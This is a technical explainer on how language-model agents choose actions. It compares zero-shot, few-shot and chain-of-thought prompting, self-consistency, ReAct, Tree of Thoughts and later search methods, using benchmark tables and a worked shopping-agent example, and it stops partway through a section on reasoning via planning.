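# Tree of thoughts and other structured reasoning methods for choosing actions with language models, compared with zero-shot and few-shot prompting

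## How a language model is prompted to choose an action

Structured search methods use a program outside a large language model to keep several partial solutions to a problem and decide which to extend. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method, in which the model proposes several next steps, scores them and drops the poor ones. Such methods are of most interest where a model has to act, by making a move in a game, typing a command or clicking on a web page, because each choice affects the ones that follow. Much simpler alternatives are to give the model the task directly, add a few solved examples, or ask for written reasoning before the action.

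### Tokens, prompts and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, such as instructions, examples and a record of what has happened so far. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a passage x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

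Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature sets how random the pick is. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these as they are, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 0 always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a temperature of 0 when their model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred. At a temperature of 0, all hundred guesses would have been the same.

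### The loop of state, action and observation

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts what it does next. An agent built on a language model consists of the model, which produces text, and a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompt, reads an action from the model's reply, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt.

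*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact notation for the loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. The context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the record of observations and actions before that choice, and the agent's policy π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability of each action given that context. The state is the true situation in the world. A model rarely has access to all of it, so the prompt contains the record instead. Action selection is the choice of aₜ, and the agent repeats this choice at each step until the task ends.

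An invented shopping agent, used here as an example, has three actions: search[words], open[product] and buy[product]. A customer wants a metal desk lamp for under $40 including delivery. The agent's search has returned three lamps. Lamp A is metal and costs $36 plus $6 for delivery, lamp B is plastic and costs $25 with free delivery, and lamp C is metal and costs $38 with free delivery. The right next action is buy[C], although lamp A has a lower listed price than lamp C.

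### Asking for the action directly

In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the customer's request, the three permitted actions, the search results and a closing line such as "Next action:". The model returns one short line, which may well be buy[A], the cheapest metal lamp on the list before delivery is added.

Few-shot prompting puts some solved cases before the same material. Each case contains a request, a page of results and the correct action. The model again returns one line. The examples show it the exact form of a valid action, so that it writes buy[C] rather than a sentence about lamp C, which the harness cannot execute. If the correct action in one example depends on a delivery charge, the model may also learn to consider delivery charges.

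Zero-shot and few-shot prompting both draw an action y from p(y | x), where x is the prompt, and differ only in what x contains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) established these terms in its tests of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. In the paper, few-shot means including examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The paper also notes that a zero-shot test can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form of answer an instruction calls for without an example.

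That advantage has shrunk. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared worked examples with zero-shot prompts on two sets of mathematics problems. Better-written examples worked better than the standard ones, but strong recent models did about as well with no examples at all. Mathematics may favour zero-shot prompts because every model has been trained on many problems in that format. An example could still help more when an agent has to use an unfamiliar command language.

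### Reasoning before the action

A chain of thought is a line of written reasoning that the model produces before its answer or action. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce one by adding a chain of thought between the input and output of each example in a few-shot prompt. In one of their examples, a robot must choose actions after a person asks for something that isn't a fruit. The chain of thought is that an energy bar is not a fruit, and the output is a plan to find the bar, pick it up, find the user and put it down.

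Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the examples were unnecessary. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first, adds the reasoning and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes.

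For the shopping agent, the first call might return that lamp B is plastic, lamp A costs $42 with delivery and lamp C costs $38. The second call then returns buy[C]. A few-shot version gets both parts in one call, because the examples show where the reasoning stops and the action begins. The model samples a chain z from p(z | x) and then an action y from p(y | x, z), so it predicts the action from text that includes the prices with delivery.

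Wei and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems to test whether the content of the chain matters or only the extra computation that comes with more tokens. In one variant the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and in another it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as having no chain, which suggests that the model does use the reasoning steps when they come before the answer. The gains from reasoning first appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models of that time wrote fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than with a direct prompt.

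The comparison below gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. Kojima and colleagues assembled the comparison partly from earlier work. The model is Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which has long since been superseded. The last row adds a vote over several chains of thought.

| Method | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
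| Direct answer | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| One chain of thought | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Several chains and a vote | 70.1% | 74.4% |

Reasoning helped far more than examples in these tests, but it did not help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of another model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

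### Several samples, one action

Self-consistency, the vote in the table's last row, keeps the most common final answer from several chains of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question and counted only their final answers. The idea is that different sound lines of reasoning reach the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The model independently draws k pairs (zᵢ, yᵢ), each a chain and its answer, and the method returns the y that occurs most often among y₁, …, yₖ. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%, against 74.4% without weighting).

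The shopping agent uses the same prompt as for a single chain, but the harness submits it five times at a temperature such as 0.7. Three chains might end in buy[C], one in buy[A] because it leaves out delivery, and one in search[steel lamp]. The harness would then execute buy[C], the most common action.

The number of samples matters when there are only a few. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports results for a small model, a compressed Qwen-2.5-7B, on the MATH500 problem set. Greedy decoding scored 71.0%, one random sample scored 69.9%, and a vote of two scored 70.0%, since two samples that disagree give no majority. A vote of four scored 75.1%, and a vote of eight scored 77.5%.

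Voting requires answers that can match, and Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. This limits its use for agents, which can word the same action in different ways. For example, three chains out of five may favour another search but each word it differently, such as search[steel lamp] and search[metal lamp]. Each wording then gets one vote, and if the other two chains both end in buy[A], buy[A] wins even though it is the worse action.

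Best of n scores the answers instead of taking a vote. The harness samples n answers, passes each to a checker or scorer V, and keeps the one with the highest V(x, zᵢ, yᵢ). *V-STaR* (2024) calls this procedure best-of-k. If only one chain in five ended in buy[C], a vote would miss it, but a checker that adds the delivery charge to the price and compares the total with $40 would find it.

The choice then depends on the scorer. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, and had it rank 100 samples for each problem. With enough training data, the verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But when they had a 6-billion-parameter verifier rank more samples per problem, accuracy rose until about 400 samples and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly,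 which are more likely to appear as the number of samples grows.

### ReAct: thoughts between actions

A chain of thought can use only what is in the prompt and the model's memory. If the shop had left delivery charges off its results page, the model would have had to guess them. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets the model alternate between reasoning and taking actions that can return new information. It might write the thought that C's delivery charge is unknown, take the action open[C], receive the observation that delivery is free, and then write buy[C].

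Yao and colleagues treat thoughts as actions by enlarging the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), where it can inform later choices. For questions that require looking things up, their agent could also search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. In one of the solved examples in the prompt, the question is how high the land is in the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The agent searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector" and finds that it extends into the High Plains. It then searches for the High Plains, gets an ambiguous page, searches again for the High Plains in the United States, and finishes with the elevation range given there.

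To isolate the effect of the thoughts, Yao and colleagues removed them from the examples but kept the actions and observations. These are their success rates in percent for PaLM with 540 billion parameters, though the figures are now dated.

| Test | Task | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | household chores in a text game | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | buying a product to order | 30.1 | 40.0 |
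| Fever | checking claims against Wikipedia | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| HotpotQA | questions that need several pages | 25.7 | 27.4 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six versions of the prompt, and ReAct averaged 57 over all six. The gains are large in the two interactive environments and small in the two lookup tasks. On HotpotQA, a plain chain of thought with no access to Wikipedia scored 29.4, slightly better than ReAct. In a hand-checked sample, 56% of the chain-of-thought failures involved invented facts, compared with none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of those from chain of thought. In some of ReAct's failures, the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

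The thoughts may not be what makes ReAct prompting work. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reran ALFWorld with altered prompts. Moving all the reasoning in the examples to the start, before any action, raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 43.3%. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task also raised it, to 36.6%. Examples from a different kind of chore hurt performance, and they concluded that ReAct prompts work mainly when the examples closely resemble the task. However, Claude Opus, the strongest model in their table with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered a good deal for at least one model.

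The ReAct pattern is still in use. *DeReAct* (2026) takes it as the baseline on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. The baseline's system prompt requires exactly one thought and one action per response. The designers of OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), judged that plain ReAct led the model to act too soon, because a model with tools in its prompt tends to use them. They added a separate thinking step in which the model gets a copy of the conversation with the tools removed.

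### Why a single pass can fail

In all of these methods, the model generates text from left to right, with no step for going back to correct an error. Every later token depends on the tokens already written. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2021 that solutions that veer off course quickly become unrecoverable. A model can write that an earlier line was wrong and start again, as reasoning models now often do, but none of the prompting methods above makes it do so.

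A chain of thought can fail at its first step in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A player who begins with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, and no combination of those makes 24. In the tree-of-thoughts experiments with GPT-4, Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of chains of thought had already failed after the first step, or about three words. Self-consistency samples more chains but does not revise the first step in any of them.

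Choosing well matters more when an action cannot be undone. A shopping agent that searches for the wrong words can search again, but once it buys a lamp, it has spent the money. Comparing several possible actions before taking one can help prevent such mistakes, but researchers disagree about how best to do this. Advocates of structured search argue that proposing, scoring and discarding partial plans is worth the extra computation when early choices matter. Sceptics reply that drawing more independent samples and choosing among them works as well with the same amount of computation. More recently, some researchers have argued that external search is largely unnecessary because models trained to reason now explore alternatives and backtrack within their own chain of thought.

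## The case for searching over reasoning steps: tree of thoughts

Yao and colleagues base their case for tree of thoughts (ToT) on an old account of how people solve problems. Starting in the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of artificial intelligence, described problem solving as a search through a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch is a step that changes it. Heuristics, or rules of thumb about which nodes look promising, guide the search towards a goal.

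Chain of thought and self-consistency both fall short of that account in two ways. They don't try different continuations at any one step, and they have no procedure for planning, looking ahead or going back. Yao and colleagues also draw an analogy with psychology, where some researchers distinguish a fast, automatic mode of thinking from a slow, deliberate one. Generating one token after another resembles the fast mode, and a search around the model would add the slow one.

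Programs searched trees of this kind long before language models existed. The chess program Deep Blue used heuristics written by its programmers, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its heuristics from data. In ToT, the language model itself reasons in words about a partial solution, then scores it. Yao and colleagues expected this to be more flexible than programmed heuristics and to need less data than learned ones.

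### Four design choices

A state in ToT is the problem plus the thoughts so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. Anyone applying ToT to a new task must make four choices about how the tree grows.

A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good and different versions, and large enough for the model to judge whether it helps. A whole book is too big for the model to write coherently, and a single token is usually too small to evaluate. Yao and colleagues used one equation per thought in the Game of 24, one word in crosswords, and a short plan for a whole passage in creative writing.

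The designer also chooses how the generator, G(p, s, k), uses model p to produce k candidate thoughts from state s. It can sample k thoughts independently from the same prompt, which works well for long thoughts because two sampled paragraphs are rarely the same. For short thoughts, independent samples often repeat each other, so the generator can instead propose thoughts by prompting the model once for a list of possible next steps. The model then generates each step with the earlier ones in its context.

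The evaluator V(p, S) scores a set of states S in one of two ways. It can score each state separately by prompting the model for a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as sure, maybe or impossible. The model may look a few steps ahead (5, 5 and 14 can reach 24 because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24) or use common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). When states are hard to score separately, as when judging the coherence of a passage, the evaluator can instead show the model all the candidates together and have it vote for the most promising. Either prompt can be run several times to make the result more consistent, but this takes more compute. Yao and colleagues argue that the scores need only be roughly right, since they are used to guide the search.

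The last choice is the order in which the search visits states. Breadth-first search advances several states together, one level at a time. Depth-first search follows one path until it finishes or looks unpromising, then backs up.

### The two algorithms, line by line

The breadth-first version takes a problem x, a number of steps T and a breadth limit b, which is the number of states to keep at each level.

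1. S₀ ← {x}. The search starts from a single state, the bare problem.
2. For t = 1, …, T, repeat lines 3 to 5.
3. S′ₜ ← {[s, z] : s ∈ Sₜ₋₁, z ∈ G(p, s, k)}. For every state that survived the last round, the generator writes k next thoughts, and the program appends each one to its parent. This gives up to b × k candidates.
4. Vₜ ← V(p, S′ₜ). The evaluator scores all the candidates.
5. Sₜ ← the b candidates with the highest scores. The program discards the others for good.
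6. Return G(p, s*, 1), where s* is the best state in the last set. One more call to the model turns that state into an answer.

The depth-first version is a procedure that calls itself. It takes a state s, its step number t and a threshold v.

1. If t > T, record the output G(p, s, 1).
2. Otherwise, go through the candidates s′ from G(p, s, k), the most promising first.
3. If V(p, {s′}) > v, run the whole procedure on s′ with step number t + 1.
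4. If the score is v or lower, skip s′ and everything that would have grown from it.

The procedure backtracks without an explicit instruction to do so. When it runs out of candidates at one state, it returns to the parent state, where the loop moves on to the next candidate.

### A Game of 24, step by step

With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search has three steps, because each equation replaces two numbers with one. The propose prompt contains one solved example and asks for possible next steps. The model then labels each resulting set of numbers three times, each time as sure, maybe or impossible. In the table below, sure counts as 2, maybe as 1 and impossible as 0. The equations and labels are illustrative, except that Yao and colleagues show the model rejecting 10, 13 and 13 after trying (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36.

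| Equation | Numbers left | Three labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |
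| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |

With b = 5, the program keeps the top five rows. Two of them (5, 10, 13 and 1, 4, 13) are dead ends, but this does no harm here because the other three are workable.

In the second round, the generator extends each of the five remaining candidates. From 6, 9, 13 it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9. With only two numbers left, the evaluator can try every operation, so it rates 4 and 6 "sure" all three times and 7 and 9 "impossible" all three times. In the third round, the generator proposes 4 × 6 = 24, and a final call to the model combines the steps into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

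A single chain of thought that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 fails, but the tree search loses only one row of the table.

### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues ran their main experiments in May 2023 with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, at a temperature of 0.7. For the Game of 24, they used a website's list of 1,362 puzzles, ranked by how long people take to solve them, and tested on puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. An answer counted as correct only if it was a valid equation that used each given number once and equalled 24. The direct and chain-of-thought prompts each contained five solved examples.

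| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Vote over 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to ten revisions | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| ToT, one state kept (b = 1) | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| ToT, five states kept (b = 5) | 74% |

Voting barely helped, because wrong chains outnumbered the occasional right one. For the revision row, the program told the model when its equation was wrong, and for the best-of-100 rows, it counted a game as solved if any of the hundred attempts was right. Even with this help, these methods fell well short of ToT with five states. The 49% for best-of-100 shows that GPT-4 could often find a solution given enough attempts, which gives sceptics grounds to argue that sampling should be compared with ToT at equal compute.

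Tree of thoughts achieved much of its gain while keeping only one line of reasoning. With this setting (b = 1), it solved 45% of games, because the model considered several equations at each step and scored them before choosing one. Keeping five states instead of one raised the share to 74%.

The creative writing task tested whether the method extends to problems without a correct answer. Given four random sentences, the model had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. ToT generated five plans and voted five times to pick one, then did the same with five passages written from that plan. GPT-4 scored each passage's coherence from 1 to 10 five times, and the scores were averaged. Across 100 inputs, direct prompting averaged 6.19, chain of thought 6.93 and ToT 7.56. Some of the paper's authors also compared pairs of ToT and chain-of-thought passages without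 knowing which method had produced which. They preferred ToT's passage in 41 pairs and chain of thought's in 21, and found the passages similar in the other 38.

That is weaker evidence than the Game of 24 results. The scores came from the same model that had voted on the plans and passages, and the human judges belonged to the research team, although they judged blind. A simpler method, asking GPT-4 to revise a directly written passage up to five times, raised the model's average rating from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above ToT's 7.56. Revising ToT's passages gave 7.91.

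Crosswords needed a deeper search. Yao and colleagues tested on 20 puzzles, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. The program turned the words already in the grid into letter constraints for the remaining clues, then prompted the model five times for words to fill in next and a confidence level for each. It explored the candidates depth-first. If the model rated any remaining clue impossible to fill, the program abandoned that state and backtracked. After at most 100 steps, it returned the deepest state it had reached.

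"Tree of Thoughts" also reports results for versions of the method with a part removed or changed, to show which parts mattered. The figures are the percentages of letters, words and whole puzzles correct.

| Method | Letters | Words | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| ToT | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| ToT, returning the best state it visited | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
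| ToT without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| ToT without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Removing backtracking cut the share of correct words from 60% to 20%, close to the level of a plain chain of thought. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because the version without it also had only 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words. Still, it is the paper's most direct evidence that backtracking helps.

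The search did worse overall without pruning, but it reached the correct solution in four puzzles, including three that the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. It returned only one of those four solutions. The evaluator had sometimes rejected correct words because it didn't recognise them. For example, GPT-4 classified "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". The pruned search also solved seven puzzles at some point but returned only four of the solutions, as shown by the row for the best state visited, which requires knowing the answer.

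ToT had little room to improve on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. On 100 grade-school math questions from GSM8K, chain of thought scored 86% and ToT 90%. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, the scores were 82% and 83%. With samples of that size, differences of four questions and one question could easily be chance. Yao and colleagues say that deliberate search may be unnecessary for tasks like these.

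The gain also depended on the model. GPT-3.5, the cheaper predecessor of GPT-4, solved only 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles with ToT. To find out why, Yao and colleagues split the two roles between the models.

| Generator | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the evaluator with the weaker model lowered the score by 10 points, while replacing the generator lowered it by 43. The bottleneck in this game was proposing good equations, and an evaluator can't choose an equation that the generator never proposes. The evaluator could well matter more in crosswords, where its mistaken rejections left whole puzzles unsolved.

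### What the designers supplied

Yao and colleagues present ToT as general, modular and usable without extra training. Direct prompting, chain of thought and self-consistency are special cases of it, as trees with limited depth or breadth, and a designer can change any one component without changing the others. The experiments support these claims, but they also build in a good deal of human knowledge about each task.

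For the Game of 24, the researchers defined a step as one equation, wrote the prompts for proposing and scoring, fixed the number of steps at three, and kept five states. For crosswords, they wrote code that converted words into letter constraints, prohibited changes to filled squares so that the search would end within ten words, and capped the run at 100 steps. For creative writing, they used a different kind of evaluator. So although the model generated and judged the thoughts, people had already worked out what a useful thought looked like.

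An agent in an unfamiliar setting has no such preparation. For the shopping agent described earlier, someone would have to decide whether a thought is a single search query or a complete plan for finding the lamp, then write the prompt that scores it. The tree, like a single chain of thought, also could not supply a delivery charge missing from the results page.

### Tree of thoughts as heuristic search

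*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes ToT in the vocabulary of tree search, which computer scientists had studied for decades before ToT. A search problem has an initial state, a successor function that returns the states reachable in one step, and a goal test. Each node has a path cost g, the cost of reaching it, and a heuristic value h, an estimate of the cost still to come. The three original ToT tasks translate into these terms as follows.

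| Component | Game of 24 | Creative writing | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors | equations listed by the model | independent samples | words listed by the model |
| Pruning | keep the best five per level | keep the best one per level | drop states the model judges hopeless |
| Search order | beam search | beam search | depth-first |
| Path cost g | none | none | none |
| Heuristic h | labels from the model | votes by the model | the model's judgement of the open clues |
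| Goal test | arithmetic | the model's judgement | a fixed check of the grid |

The method Yao and colleagues call breadth-first search is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of states per level and never returns to one it has dropped. The 74% success rate in the Game of 24 therefore comes from comparing alternatives and carrying several forward, not from backtracking. Of the three tasks, only crosswords tested whether being able to backtrack helps a model.

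The translation also shows that ToT gives up a guarantee available in classical search. A*, a standard search algorithm, always expands the node with the lowest g + h, and it is certain to find a lowest-cost solution if the heuristic h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. The scores in ToT usually express how likely a state is to succeed, so higher is better, and they can't simply be added to a cost. Taking h = −log(probability of success) fixes the direction and the scale, but it doesn't make the estimate admissible. In every implementation that Sharon surveyed, the heuristic values come from a language model or another learned estimator rather than an explicit model of the task, even when a program could easily check a finished answer.

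A language model can also give different successors for the same state when queried twice, which undermines the usual proofs that a search will find a solution if there is one. And since a state in ToT is a sequence of thoughts, the program treats two routes to the same position as different states. In the worked game above, the numbers 4 and 6 can arise from (6, 9, 13), (4, 4, 10) or (3, 4, 9), so three copies of one position could take up three of the five places. A program can spot duplicates in arithmetic, but Sharon considers doing so reliably for free text an open problem.

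Levin tree search, a classical method, needs no separate evaluator. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies it to tree of thoughts, using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own thoughts. The search always expands the node with the lowest d/π, where d is the node's depth and π is the product of the probabilities of the thoughts leading to it. For a node two steps down, reached by thoughts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, d/π is 2/0.2 = 10. For a node one step down with a probability of 0.05, it is 1/0.05 = 20, so the search expands the deeper node first. The method needs independently sampled thoughts, because when the model proposes thoughts in a list, the probability of each one depends on those before it.

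This avoids the scoring calls but relies on likely thoughts also being good ones. GPT-4's results on the Game of 24 give some reason to doubt that assumption, since most of its chains of thought had already failed at the first equation.

### How much backtracking a search needs

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) formalizes the argument for backtracking. It models generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and lets the program resume from any state it has already seen. The aim is to reach a target state in as few generations as possible.

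Their main example is a path of n steps on which each generation advances one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise reaches a dead end. A single chain completes the path with probability 1/2ⁿ, and k independent chains succeed with probability at most k/2ⁿ. With ten steps, one chain in 1,024 succeeds on average. A program that can return to the last good state tries again from there after each failure. Each step then takes two generations on average, so the whole path takes an average of 2n, or 20 for ten steps. The advantage over independent chains grows exponentially with the length of the path.

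The same analysis cuts against wide trees. Let O(x) be the smallest expected number of generations needed to reach the target from x. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that the best strategy keeps one current state and draws successors from it until one has a lower O, then moves there and repeats. Drawn as a tree, the result is a central path with single leaves hanging off it, which gives the method its name. If L is the set of states with a lower O than x, and P(x, L) is the probability of landing in it, then

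O(x) = (1 + Σ P(x, y) · O(y)) / P(x, L), with the sum over all y in L.

On the example path, the only better state is the next one, so O falls by exactly 1/P = 2 with each step forward.

The proof assumes exact knowledge of O, which no language model provides. If the errors are random and the program can average repeated estimates, a version of the strategy still works reasonably well. If the errors can fall in the worst possible places, even small ones can make any efficient strategy fail. One possible explanation for the gap between 45% and 74% in the Game of 24 is that the extra four states mainly protected against bad scores. In the paper's own test on the game, a practical version of the method solved 81% using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for ToT. The 81% is the better of two runs, so the advantage in accuracy may be smaller than it looks.

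### Making branches differ by design

Searching a tree is worth the extra computation only if its branches differ. ToT relies on random sampling to make them differ, but a model that strongly favors one approach may write it five times in slightly different words. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller, a model call that picks a different high-level action for each branch from a list prepared in advance. The generator then writes a thought that follows the chosen action, and an evaluator scores the thoughts and keeps the best, as in ToT. The controller can also choose to finish early.

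In one task, the model has to argue for a ban on single-use plastics. The controller might choose the success of existing bans as the topic and an example as the form of argument. The program then writes the opening words "For example" into the model's response, and the model has to continue from there. Another branch gets a different topic and opening, so the two branches differ from the first word.

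Bamberger and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on the creative prompts in NoveltyBench. The model wrote eight responses per prompt with each method, and a trained classifier counted how many were meaningfully different. They limited the trees to one level of thoughts to measure only the effect of branching. These are the results at a temperature of 1.0.

| Method | Distinct responses out of 8 | Quality score |
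|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.41 | 2.25 |
| ToT | 2.78 | 2.40 |
| Chain of thought | 3.00 | 2.66 |
| ToT, actions listed in the prompt | 3.29 | 2.70 |
| Chain of thought, actions listed in the prompt | 3.76 | 3.23 |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.94 | 3.73 |

ToT's branches were slightly less varied than independent chains of thought, even though ToT relies on exploring alternatives. Listing the actions in the prompt increased variety for both methods, but assigning an action to each branch and forcing the branch's opening words increased it considerably more. The methods ranked in much the same order at lower temperatures.

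Because the program records every choice, researchers can also study which choices lead to good results. Bamberger and colleagues generated thousands of arguments and fitted a statistical model that predicted their quality from the sequence of actions. The order and combination of actions predicted quality better than a list of which actions appeared. They then wrote new arguments from untried sequences with high predicted quality, and these beat arguments from randomly chosen sequences in 78.7% of comparisons judged by a language model. In a separate check with 288 people, the language model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

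All of these results concern writing, where many answers are acceptable, so they don't show whether more varied branches also help an agent find the one right action. The system as built can't call tools or hold a multi-turn conversation. It also requires control over the first words of the model's response, which the major commercial models don't offer. The menu is one more thing a person has to design for each task.

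### Merging branches, and searching inside one prompt

In a tree, branches can't join, so good ideas from different branches can't be combined. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction by allowing a thought to have several parents. It also lets the model rework a thought in place. To sort a long list of digits, the program splits it into short lists, then has the model sort each one and merge the results. With GPT-3.5 and lists of 128 digits, the median number of errors was about 62% lower than with ToT, and the cost was more than 31% lower. On lists of 32, the method was barely better than the cheaper of two ToT set-ups. The advantage seems to come from dividing the work into pieces that the model can handle, and the user has to specify that division before the run starts. Besta and colleagues also credit Long with devising a tree-of-thought method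 independently in 2023.

*Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) removes the outside program instead. Its few-shot examples show an entire search, including dead ends and returns to earlier steps, and the model then carries out a similar search within a single response. On the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 71% this way with one call per puzzle. In the paper's comparison, ToT solved 69% with about 109 calls per puzzle. The two-puzzle lead means little, so the method's advantage here is that it needs far fewer calls. On crosswords, the paper reports 52% of words correct against 46.5% for ToT, but Yao and colleagues had reported 60% for ToT, so the claim to have beaten it is doubtful.

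Sel and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on 900 examples instead of only changing its prompt. Training on ordinary chains of thought raised its success rate in the Game of 24 from 3% to 12%, while training on written-out searches raised it to 63%, more than three times what the same family of model had achieved with ToT's external search.

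## Search over actions that change an environment

In the Game of 24, a program can abandon a bad equation by deleting it from the text. An action that an agent has carried out may be harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into an epistemic state and a world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside the model, and how much of it a program can restore depends on the action. Reading a product page doesn't change the world state. An action counts as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take too many resources.

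A search also needs to determine the result of each action. A thought such as 13 − 9 = 4 includes its result, but open[C] leads to a page that the model hasn't seen. The language model can predict the page, which is safe but may be wrong, or the search can execute the action and read the real one. Feedback from outside the model is usually more reliable than the model's own assessment, as Sharon notes, but someone has to build the tools that collect it for each kind of task.

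### Predicting the result: reasoning via planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces reasoning via planning (RAP), a method that predicts the results of actions. RAP uses one language model in two roles. As the agent, the model samples possible actions from p(a | s, c), where s is the current state and c is a prompt with examples. As the world model, it receives a different prompt c′ and predicts the next state from p(s′ | s, a, c′). In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into given stacks, the state describes where every block is. If the action is to pick up the orange block, the world model writes the new description, whereas a chain of thought would list only the moves.

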